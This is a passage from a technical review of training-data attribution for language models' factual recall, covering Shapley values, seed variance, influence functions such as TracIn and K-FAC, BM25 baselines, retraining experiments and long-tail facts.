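| They are independent | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| They need each other | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10% | 5 |

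The recovered gains of A and B add up to 160 per cent in the top row and 20 per cent in the bottom row. They add up to 100 per cent only when the groups do not interact or their interactions cancel. In a real experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models on three groups of questions separately, and the recovered gains averaged 83, 70 and 31 per cent, a total of 184 per cent. A recovered gain of 83 per cent for one group therefore does not mean that the other questions account for only 17 per cent.

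The Shapley values add up to the total gain, but they are the same in all three rows, so they don't show how the groups interact. Someone deciding whether it is safe to drop group A needs the removal figure, while someone who can train on only one group needs the recovered gain.

The bottom row resembles the relation between pretraining and a later stage that improves recall. Suppose pretraining gave the model a weak link between the Rosenblatt Award and Michio Sugeno, and reinforcement learning then made Sugeno its top answer to a question about the award. If both stages were needed, each is responsible for the whole gain on that question by the removal definition. By the training-alone definition, neither gets any credit, and by the Shapley value, each gets half. Attribution to the reinforcement learning data therefore takes the pretrained model as given.

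### Cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose that fifty training examples state the Sugeno fact in different words, and that any one of them is enough to teach it. Removing any one example changes nothing, but removing all fifty would leave the model unable to answer the question. Training on just one of them produces the full gain. Each example has a Shapley value of one fiftieth of a question, and fact tracing lists all fifty. If the model needed thirty of the examples to learn the fact, training on one alone would also change nothing, but the Shapley values would stay the same.

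Adding up the effects of fifty single removals would therefore give zero, even for a group that taught the model a fact. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) identifies the same weakness in standard influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of removing examples and cannot capture interactions among the examples in a group.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on Wikipedia and tested it by having it rank lists of possible answers. For each fact the model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both of the fact's entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common. They then trained a second model on the text that remained after all these deletions. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough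 support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

The small fall is the net result of larger changes in both directions. By these percentages, the first model had learned about 660 of the facts. The second model failed 261 of those but got roughly 160 others right that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting the sentences about Warsaw stopped "Warsaw" from competing with other capitals as an answer, so the model could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. That would be a removal effect on a fact that the deleted sentences never mentioned.

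The model still answered correctly on about 400 facts after the deletion. The search may have missed sentences that used other names for the entities, and the model may have guessed some answers or inferred them from related text. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, a model that learns Barack Obama was born in Honolulu can infer that he was born in Hawaii. Their matching mostly finds literal statements, so fact tracing would usually miss the Honolulu sentence as a source for "Hawaii".

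Conversely, an example may state a fact the model already knew. Fact tracing lists the example, but removing it or training on it alone doesn't change whether the model answers the question about that fact correctly. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. To avoid it, they looked for facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning, and built a second test from invented entities, such as "entity-3300", that no earlier training could have covered.

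A model can fail a question about a fact it has already learned, and a very small change may correct the answer. If the correct first token, "Michio", has a probability of 0.28 and "Geoffrey" has 0.30, one example that moves 0.02 from "Geoffrey" to "Michio" reverses their order. Removing that example would lower accuracy by a whole question but lower the probability of the correct token by only 0.02. Akyürek and colleagues note that fine-tuning may contribute little in such cases even though the answer changes.

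Other examples teach only the form of the answer. They can raise a model's exact-match score without raising its score under more lenient grading, and fact tracing will not find them, since they state none of the facts in the test. Training can also make the form worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 63.1 to 43.8, while its accuracy in choosing the right answer from a list barely changed.

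Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's value depends on the score, the training method and the rest of the data. They also require that an example's value for the sum of two scores equal the sum of its values for each. Researchers could use this condition to separate form from recall by computing an example's value under the tolerant grader, then its value for the difference between the strict and tolerant scores. The two values add up to its value under the strict grader. The effect of removing an example can be split the same way.

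Llama gained 16 points on held-out questions in Natural Questions, but fact tracing in the reinforcement learning data should find almost nothing for held-out questions. Only retraining, or an estimate of its result, can connect that gain to particular training examples.

### Chance differences between training runs

Retraining has its own problem, which is that two runs on identical data produce different models. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model samples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that some pairs of image classifiers trained with different seeds differed in test accuracy by more than 1 per cent. Much of this difference was luck with particular test images. After long training, the network that did best on one half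 of the test images was no better than average on the other half.

Language models vary in the same way. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used a Llama model with 1 billion weights to test methods that try to undo the effect of chosen training examples. Across five training seeds, the results for some methods covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes.

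Llama's gain of 16 points came from 10,000 training questions, an average of 0.0016 points each. One test question out of 3,300 is worth 0.03 points, about twenty times as much. If accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a modest figure invented for illustration, researchers would need about 780,000 training runs with a given question and as many without it to bring the standard error down to half of a 0.0016-point effect. If the effects added up, removing 1,000 questions would lower accuracy by 1.6 points, and one run with them and one without would give about the same relative precision.

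Researchers can reduce the noise by using the same seed for both runs. *LoRIF* did this with a language model trained on only 1,024 passages. It selected 50 passages to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with one passage missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. It also turned off other sources of randomness and kept all later batches the same. This probably helps less in reinforcement learning, because a tiny change in the weights can change a sampled answer, and the model trains on different text from that point on.

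Sindlinger and colleagues trained both models from the same initial weights, but only once each and with the data in different orders. Chance may therefore explain some of the 261 lost facts and 160 gained ones. A second model trained on the full Wikipedia text, in another order, would show how many answers change when no text is removed.

### Comparing distributions of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this randomness part of the definition. They treat a training run as a random draw from all the models that the same data could produce. An example's influence is then the difference between two distributions of scores, one over runs with the example and one over runs without it. If *P*D is the distribution of a score over runs on the full data, the distributional influence of example *z* is

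$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\left(P_D \,\|\, P_{D \setminus z}\right),$$

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the difference in means, which is what averaging over seeds estimates, or the change in variance. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

These measures can give different results. Suppose every run that includes a certain example gives "Michio Sugeno" a probability of 0.5. Without the example, half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1. Removing the example leaves the mean at 0.5 but makes the result vary from run to run. In two experiments with small networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8 per cent of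 their subsets in one experiment and 11 per cent in the other, close to the 10 per cent expected if the rankings were unrelated.

Reinforcement learning is likely to produce such uneven effects. If a model answers a training question correctly 1 per cent of the time, and that probability stays the same throughout, it has about a 33 per cent chance of answering correctly at least once in 40 attempts, the number Yang and colleagues allow. In the other two thirds of runs, the question never produces a reward signal. An average over seeds would combine runs in which the question may have mattered a great deal with runs in which it could hardly have mattered.

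The distributional view also changes how to judge an attribution method. Earlier researchers had found that gradient-based estimates failed to predict what happens when one example is removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeated the test with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The gradient-based estimates had a correlation close to zero with the results from individual retrained models, but when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 90 per cent. They conclude that single-example removal is "not broken, just noisy". But the concrete network trains in only 580 steps, and hundreds of repetitions for each removed example would take far too much computation for a language model with billions of weights.

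For large models, it is more practical to measure the effects of groups of training examples, which can be larger than the noise. *GUDA* (2026) does this for image generators, with groups such as the works in one artistic style. It uses unlearning instead of retraining, adjusting the finished model to approximate one that was never trained on the group.

A group result depends on how researchers group the examples, and it does not show which members are responsible. Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for 22 British health centres whose patient records they used to predict colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly, which may be why its records made the predictions worse. This value applies to the centre as a whole, so some of its patients'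 records may still have improved the predictions.

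## Estimating influence from gradients, and how well it finds facts

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model, which avoids the extra computation and the noise of comparing separate runs. Frank Hampel described them in 1974 as a tool for robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The method uses calculus to predict the effect of a small change, making the example count slightly more or less in training rather than deleting it.

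The query is the behaviour that researchers want to explain. For facts, it is usually a question and one answer. The influence score estimates how a training example changes the model's loss on that answer.

### From one example to a change in the answer

Let ℓ(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* for a model with weights θ. Training on *n* examples looks for the weights θ* with the lowest average loss. Now let one example *z* count slightly more, by adding a small multiple ε of its loss:

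$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta)\right].$$

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting ε = −1/*n* amounts to removing *z*, because the added term cancels *z*'s part of the average.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

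As ε moves away from zero, the second term upsets this balance, and the weights have to shift until the first term restores it. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slopes change as the weights move. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of these rates of change for the average training loss, with one row and one column for every weight. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives

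$$H \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the query's loss gives the change in that loss. For removal, ε is −1/*n*, and the two minus signs cancel. Removing *z* therefore changes the loss on query *q* by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(q, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

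The influence score *I*(*z*, *q*) is this expression without the factor 1/*n*, which is the same for every example. The gradient on the right describes how *z* pushes on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the rest of the training data constrain the weights less. The gradient on the left measures how much that change affects the model's performance on the query.

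A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example supports the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues use this sign convention. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because it describes how the loss changes when the example is given more weight, so helpful examples have negative scores.

An invented model with two weights and 100 training examples shows the calculation. Its loss has a curvature of 8 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, and the two weights don't interact:

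$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.125 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query's gradient is (1, 1). The table compares three training examples.

| Example | Gradient | Product with the query's gradient | Influence score | Change in query loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.5 | +0.005 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | +0.020 |
| C | (4, −1) | 3 | −1.5 | −0.015 |

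The inverse Hessian turns example B's gradient of (0, 1) into (0, 2). After division by 100, this means that removing B would raise both the second weight and the query's loss by 0.02. That would lower an answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.098. Example A's gradient is four times as long as B's, but removing A has a quarter of the effect because the other examples tightly constrain the first weight. Multiplying the gradients without the inverse Hessian makes example C appear helpful, but its influence score is negative.

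Because the Hessian is symmetric, swapping the training example and the query leaves the score unchanged. To first order, training on a passage about the Rosenblatt Award raises the log-probability of "Michio Sugeno" as an answer exactly as much as the same amount of training on that question and answer would raise the log-probability of the passage. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this symmetry by retraining simple image classifiers. It compared how much removing a training image changed the loss on a test image with how much adding the test image to the training set changed the loss on the training image. The correlations between the two effects ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

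At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so their influence scores for any query also add up to zero. The scores are therefore unsuitable for dividing a gain among examples as Shapley values do. Each influence score estimates what one example contributes when all the others are present.

### Making the calculation small enough

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. The gradients are also a problem, since each training example's gradient is as large as the model itself. A common remedy is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Products between the short lists approximate those between the full gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues took this step from TRAK, a 2023 method, and kept 4,096 numbers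 for each weight matrix. Akyürek and colleagues avoided projection in their tests because the compression itself could have caused a poor result.

The simplest way to deal with the Hessian is to leave it out. **Gradient similarity** compares the gradients of the example and the query directly, so it can go wrong, as it does with example C. Researchers usually scale every gradient to the same length first so that a few examples with very large gradients don't top every ranking, but this discards the size of each example's effect. In the invented case, A and B both get a similarity of 0.71.

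**TracIn**, introduced by Garima Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, adds up gradient products over the course of training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \ell(q, \theta_t)^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_t),$$

where the sum runs over the steps that trained on *z*, and η is the step size. Each term approximates how much the query's loss fell in that step. With small steps, the scores of all the examples add up to roughly the total fall in the query's loss, so TracIn does divide a gain among them. But it credits whichever example came at that step, even if another would have taught the model the same thing a moment later. It also needs the weights from every step. In practice researchers save a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training; Akyürek and colleagues used three.

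**K-FAC** keeps an approximation of the curvature. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which never has negative curvature, and estimates it from tokens the model samples. It ignores interactions between layers. Within one weight matrix, the gradient is a product of the inputs to that matrix and the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC treats these two as independent, so it can store two small tables instead of a huge one. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 weights, this reduces 17.6 trillion entries to 17.8 million.

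**EK-FAC** makes another pass through the data to correct the estimated strength of the curvature in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues found that its scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with those of K-FAC, and they used K-FAC, which takes less compute.

**TrackStar** estimates curvature from the gradients of the training text. This takes a single pass through the data but only roughly approximates the true curvature. It also includes the queries' gradients in the estimate and shrinks about 1,000 directions in which the queries are most prominent. If every query has the form "X was born in Y", for example, this can stop the shared wording from determining the ranking.

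Better estimates of curvature take more computation. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that EK-FAC took 5 hours of GPU time on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, while gradient similarity took half an hour. They left EK-FAC out of their tests at 8 billion weights. Ko and colleagues save time by using the symmetry of influence. They train the model briefly on the query, then measure how its loss changes on each training example. This needs gradients only for the query. For one image model, they found that computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as computing a loss.

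### Assumptions that a short fine-tuning run breaks

The derivation assumes the weights are at a minimum, where any small change to the weights raises the training loss, but fine-tuning usually stops before reaching one. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that the loss of a neural network is often flat, or curves downward, in some directions. If the curvature is zero in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and negative curvature in a direction reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score.

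The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Adding 0.5 in the invented case would halve B's score, from 2 to 1, but lower A's only from 0.50 to 0.47. Damping has the same effect as penalizing the weights for moving away from their trained values. The score then estimates the result of retraining under this penalty, which may differ from the result of removing the example and training from scratch.

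The formula also leaves out the weights from which fine-tuning began. This would be harmless if training always ended at the same minimum. In a short run, however, the model stays close to its pretrained weights, and the order of the examples matters. Suppose someone skips an example at one step, which leaves the weights displaced by δ from where they would have been. With a small displacement, each later step of size η changes it according to

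$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, \delta_t,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *H*ₜ the Hessian at that step. With a step size of 0.1 and the curvatures from the invented case, a displacement of the first weight shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step, while one of the second weight keeps 95 per cent. After five more steps, 0.03 per cent of the first displacement remains and 77 per cent of the second. An early example can therefore have lost its effect by the end of training even if a late one with the same gradient still matters.

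Unrolling methods, such as SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025), follow the training run in this way. Sindlinger and colleagues expect these methods to come closer to the true effect of removing training examples, but did not test them because they are hard to apply to many queries at once.

A researcher can't tell from any of this how large the errors are for a particular fine-tuned model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one fine-tuning experiment in which EK-FAC matched the effects of removing training examples more closely than TrackStar did, and another in which leaving out the curvature often worked equally well.

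### Aiming the query at the gain

Accuracy would be the ideal query for explaining a factual gain, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the influence function would estimate zero influence for every training example. Accuracy stays constant as the weights change slightly, then jumps when a different answer becomes the most probable.

The loss on the correct answer has a useful slope, but it can fall without the model getting the question right. If "Michio Sugeno" rises from 0.06 to 0.12 while a rival name rises from 0.24 to 0.30, the model still gives the wrong name. A better query is the margin between the right answer *y*₊ and a wrong one *y*₋:

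$$m_\theta = \log p_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_- \mid x).$$

The margin is −1.39 before this change and −0.92 after it, and the right answer becomes more probable than the rival when the margin passes zero. Because the loss is the negative log-probability, an example's influence on the margin is *I*(*z*, *y*₊) − *I*(*z*, *y*₋). An example that only teaches the model to answer with a short name may raise both log-probabilities equally, and its influence on the margin is then zero.

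Sindlinger and colleagues used this difference, but they scaled the gradients to equal length, so it no longer exactly equals the influence on the margin. They found that ranking by the difference gave fairly similar results to ranking by the correct answer alone for facts, but very different results for some points of grammar.

Subtracting the margin before fine-tuning, as in *m*after − *m*before, leaves every influence score unchanged, because no fine-tuning example can affect the earlier model and *m*before is therefore a constant. The choice of questions does matter. Akyürek and colleagues selected facts for which the right answer was absent from the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. The gradients of several queries can be added, so one score can estimate an example's effect on the total margin across all the questions that changed from wrong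 to right.

Unlike fact tracing, this approach can cover held-out questions, because the formula doesn't require a training example to state the fact in the query. A full account would also include the questions that changed from right to wrong, since they reduce the gain.

The answer text in a query can greatly affect the results. In a separate task, finding unsafe training examples, Jiao and colleagues compared queries that used a reference response with queries that used the model's own unsafe response. On one set of examples, LESS, a method based on the cosine similarity of gradients, scored 0.72 out of 1 with the reference responses and 0.006 with the model's own.

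### Finding sentences that state the fact

The usual baseline for fact tracing is BM25, a formula from search engines. It ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "Sugeno" counts for far more than "received". BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same ranking for a model that had never trained on the passages.

Even so, BM25 scored highest in the first large comparison. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model from Google, on the encyclopedia sentences in their benchmark, FTRACE. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the highest-ranked supporting sentence comes first, half a point if it comes second, and so on. BM25 reached 77.6 out of 100, while TracIn reached 48.6. The conditions favoured TracIn, because it ranked only a short list containing all the supporting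 sentences and about 300 others.

TracIn did better, at 62.4, when computed from pretraining checkpoints, even though the model had learned the tested facts in fine-tuning. The scores may therefore have depended more on shared content than on what the model learned from a particular sentence. The most useful gradients came from the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token. These gradients also carry information about context, but matching words would naturally show up in them.

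The order reversed on invented facts, where TracIn scored 100, again from a short list, and BM25 scored 87.7. Each invented entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a supporting sentence often shared few words with the query. Invented facts also avoid saturation, which weakens influence scores because the gradient is close to zero once the model is nearly certain of an answer.

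Later work on larger models found similar limits. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Laura Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Tyler Chang and colleagues (2025), who introduced TrackStar, also found it worse than BM25 at retrieving text that states a fact. They treated finding text that affects the model's prediction as a separate task, and Jiao and colleagues cite their work as evidence that influence methods are good at that task.

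### Retraining after removing the top-ranked examples

Jiao and colleagues measured both abilities on the same data. They took 285 facts from FTRACE, with ten supporting examples for each, and added 5,000 unrelated examples. They then ranked the examples with each method, removed the top ten and retrained the model. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Supporting examples in BM25's top 50 | Supporting examples in LESS's top 50 | Facts correct after removing BM25's top 10 | Facts correct after removing LESS's top 10 |
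|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 78.0 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.8 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.6 | 3.6 | 39.3 | 29.3 |

BM25 is far better at finding examples that state the fact, but removing the examples LESS selects lowers accuracy more. Both can be true because removing a statement of a fact has little effect if the model already knew the fact or could learn it from other examples. An example that states a different fact, which BM25 would usually rank low, may still teach the model how to complete that kind of sentence or make certain names more likely as answers.

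Akyürek, Ruis and their colleagues counted how many supporting texts a method retrieved, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from training. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. A poor retrieval score shows that a high influence score is weak evidence that an example states the fact, but it doesn't by itself show that the influence estimate is wrong.

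The 10-point difference in the retraining results is about 28 of the 285 facts, and variation between training runs may account for part of it. Retraining a third set of models after removing random examples would give the two methods a common baseline.

Jiao and colleagues also designed a test in which shared words would be less helpful. They took facts whose answers were among 20 entities and replaced half the answers for each entity with a false one. In one training example, the country where caciocavallo cheese originated became Canada instead of Italy. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, trained the models, and looked for test questions on which the models repeatedly gave the planted kind of false answer. The 8-billion-weight Llama model did so on 44 per cent of test questions after this training, and on 2 per cent without it.

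In the paper's example of such a question, the model was asked where Pietro Ferrero died and answered "Canada" instead of "Italy", though the training example shown was about cheese. This is more like explaining a gain on held-out questions than ordinary fact tracing, because the training examples change an answer that they don't state.

The table below shows the results for the 8-billion-weight model. Representation similarity compares the numbers inside the model as it processes two texts, and the gradient product is gradient similarity without scaling the gradients to equal length. The last column gives the share of the selected questions that the model still answered falsely after retraining without the top ten examples for each entity.

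| Method | Relevant examples found in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank | False answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3% | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 62.5% | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Gradient product | 22.6% | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 62.6% | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 0.991 | 23.0% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beats simpler methods once those methods no longer benefit from shared wording. Most of their scores support this for BM25, but the gradient product's scores in this table do not. Representation similarity, which uses no gradients, finds almost exactly as many relevant examples as gradient similarity.

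Retrieval and retraining results don't agree well in this test, although the researchers intended them to. Gradient similarity and representation similarity have nearly identical retrieval scores, but their effects on false answers differ by 19 points. LESS has the best reciprocal rank but only a moderate effect.

The figure of 1 per cent is surprisingly low, because each entity had about 60 examples with false answers on average, and around 50 remained after the removal. The low figure could be a real effect of removing those particular examples, or the result of an unusual training run. The results for the smaller models help little, because the percentages in the paper imply that they rest on at most about 25 questions for Pythia and 37 for Llama. On Pythia, BM25 and gradient similarity differ by roughly one question.

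### Checking the scores on facts lost in retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on the 261 facts that their first Wikipedia model had learned but their second, trained without the supporting sentences, had not. They added 52 facts chosen the same way for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. They ranked a sample of 5 million training sentences, along with the supporting sentences for each fact, by their influence on the margin between the right answer and wrong ones.

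A sentence counted as a hit if it named both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France. At most 26 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were hits for the Wikipedia model, and 35 per cent for the Common Corpus model. TrackStar did best, K-FAC came close, and gradient similarity did worst. These rates are low but well above chance. If a fact had 100 supporting sentences among the 5 million, a randomly chosen sentence would be a hit about 0.002 per cent of the time.

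BM25 did worse than the best influence method in this test, partly because of the query. The sentences "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so taking the difference between their BM25 scores leaves little besides a search for "France". BM25 did substantially better when the query was only the correct sentence. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on whether the query contains a wrong answer.

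The researchers also classified the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each Wikipedia fact. Of these, 19 per cent named both entities in the fact and 66 per cent named just one. Sentences naming one entity are much more common in the training text than sentences naming both, and they may raise the general probability of an answer without linking it to the subject. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these also named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to gradient scaling, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

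Some of these apparent misses may have been real causes. A strict hit rate counts only sentences with both names, but the deletions before retraining also included sentences with only one, so the retraining result doesn't show which kind caused the loss.

Chance may also have lowered the hit rates. If the 158 facts that only the second Wikipedia model learned came entirely from differences between training runs, a similar number of the 261 losses probably did too, which would leave only about 100 facts that depended on the deleted sentences. The share due to chance may be smaller, since removing competing answers could explain some of the gains.

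## Two kinds of rare example

Researchers have to group examples before retraining on them, and an obvious way is by rarity, which has two meanings in this research. A long-tail fact is rare because few pretraining documents state it. A correct answer can also be rare because the model seldom produces it. The number of documents depends only on the pretraining data, whereas the frequency of the answer also depends on the model, the wording of the question and the sampling settings.

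The two often occur together, but all four combinations are possible. Nobody has counted the documents behind these examples, so their placement in the table is a judgement.

| | The model usually answers correctly | The model rarely answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Many documents state the fact | Where is Paris? (France) | Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? (Oasis) |
| Few documents state the fact | In which country was a little-known physicist with an Italian name born? (Italy) | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? (Michio Sugeno) |

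Calderon and colleagues use the Oasis question to illustrate a fact that a model can recall in only one direction. The model can correctly answer where Oasis first played, but not who first played at the Boardwalk. The same documents contain the answers to both questions, so the number of documents cannot explain the difference.

The fact about the physicist is easy because the model can guess it. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Enrico Fermi, whose name alone suggests Italy. Fermi is famous, but the same guess would work for someone with a similarly Italian name whom hardly any documents mention.

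### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the main entity in a question and the entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then tested models trained on those documents, with four example questions and answers in each prompt.

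Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents naming both entities. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. Documents that name only one entity seem to matter less. Among questions with fewer than five documents naming both, accuracy was unrelated to the number naming just one.

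Unclear wording is unlikely to explain why models do worse on questions about rare facts. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest related training documents.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large web dataset. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that named both entities, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had lost few, so accuracy had little room to fall.

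Kandpal and colleagues deleted about 30 per cent of the dataset and trained the second model for 30 per cent fewer steps. They compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. A generally weaker model could show a similar pattern, because it has more correct answers to lose on questions about common facts. Kandpal and colleagues describe the second model as only slightly worse overall, so shorter training probably explains only part of the fall. Scoring both models on questions whose documents remained would show how much of the fall it explains.

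The counts are also rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent had something relevant. If the same proportions hold for rare facts, a count of 30 includes about 10 documents that answer the question. The researchers dropped questions with a count of zero as likely errors, so the results don't cover facts that the model never read.

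### Names that appear together

A document that names both entities in a fact can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. Elazar and colleagues tested this with BERT and similar older models, which fill in blanks in sentences. They asked whether these models pick the name that appears most often alongside the subject, whatever the sentence says about it.

Changing the counts and retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the effect from existing models. They counted the sentences in Wikipedia and a collection of books that name both a subject and a possible answer. For each subject, they compared the two answers that appear with it most often. The web browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. They then gave the models sentences that express the real relation, such as "Safari is a product of …", and others that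 don't, such as "Safari was sold to …".

The estimate compares pairs within the same broad range *c* of sentence counts:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_c P(c)\left[P(\text{model picks } o \mid o \text{ is top}, c) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid o \text{ is not top}, c)\right],$$

where *o* is the possible answer, and "top" means that it is the subject's most frequent companion. For the smaller BERT model, the effect was 18.5 percentage points. A model that was always right would score 0.2, and one that always picked the most frequent companion would score 100. Across 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds, the average was 17.8. The effect varied greatly by relation, from almost nothing for occupations to 58 points for capitals and manufacturers.

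The method assumes that the researchers measured everything that affects both the counts and the model's choice. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, and they did not estimate how much an unmeasured factor could change the result.

If the effect is real, how easily a model recalls a fact depends on both how many documents state it and how often its subject appears with other possible answers. In one row of the data, the television series *True Detective* appears with its network, HBO, in 116 sentences, yet the model answered "Netflix".

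### Rare facts in newer models

Both experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on rare Natural Questions items. Their test could not distinguish between a fact missing from the weights and one the model had stored but failed to recall.

In 2026, Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately, comparing facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. By their measure, Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it stored, it could recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones without reasoning.

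Multiplying these figures gives overall recall of about 60 per cent for rare facts and 84 per cent for popular ones. Most of this gap comes from how well the model recalls the facts it has stored. If it stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, overall recall of rare facts would rise only to 63 per cent. If it recalled the rare facts it already stored as well as the popular ones, the figure would rise to 80 per cent.

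The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall tests. If the recall tests were independent, pass rates on each test of 96 per cent for popular facts and 89 per cent for rare ones would produce the 21-point gap. They are surely not independent, so the difference on each test is probably larger than 7 points, but it could be well below 21.

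Page views are also an imperfect guide to rarity in the training data. Every fact in the test comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in pretraining, and other websites may repeat these facts. The results are therefore weak evidence about facts that appear once on an obscure web page. The gap between the shares of popular and rare facts that a model stores is much wider in smaller models, such as the version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. More of the errors in the models that Yang and colleagues trained may therefore occur because the facts are missing from the weights.

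Recall also depends on the direction of the question, as in the Oasis example. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question asked for the object and 74 per cent when it asked for the subject. With multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed version, and nine did better. The models could recognise the right name but often failed to produce it.

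### Rare images and similar test images

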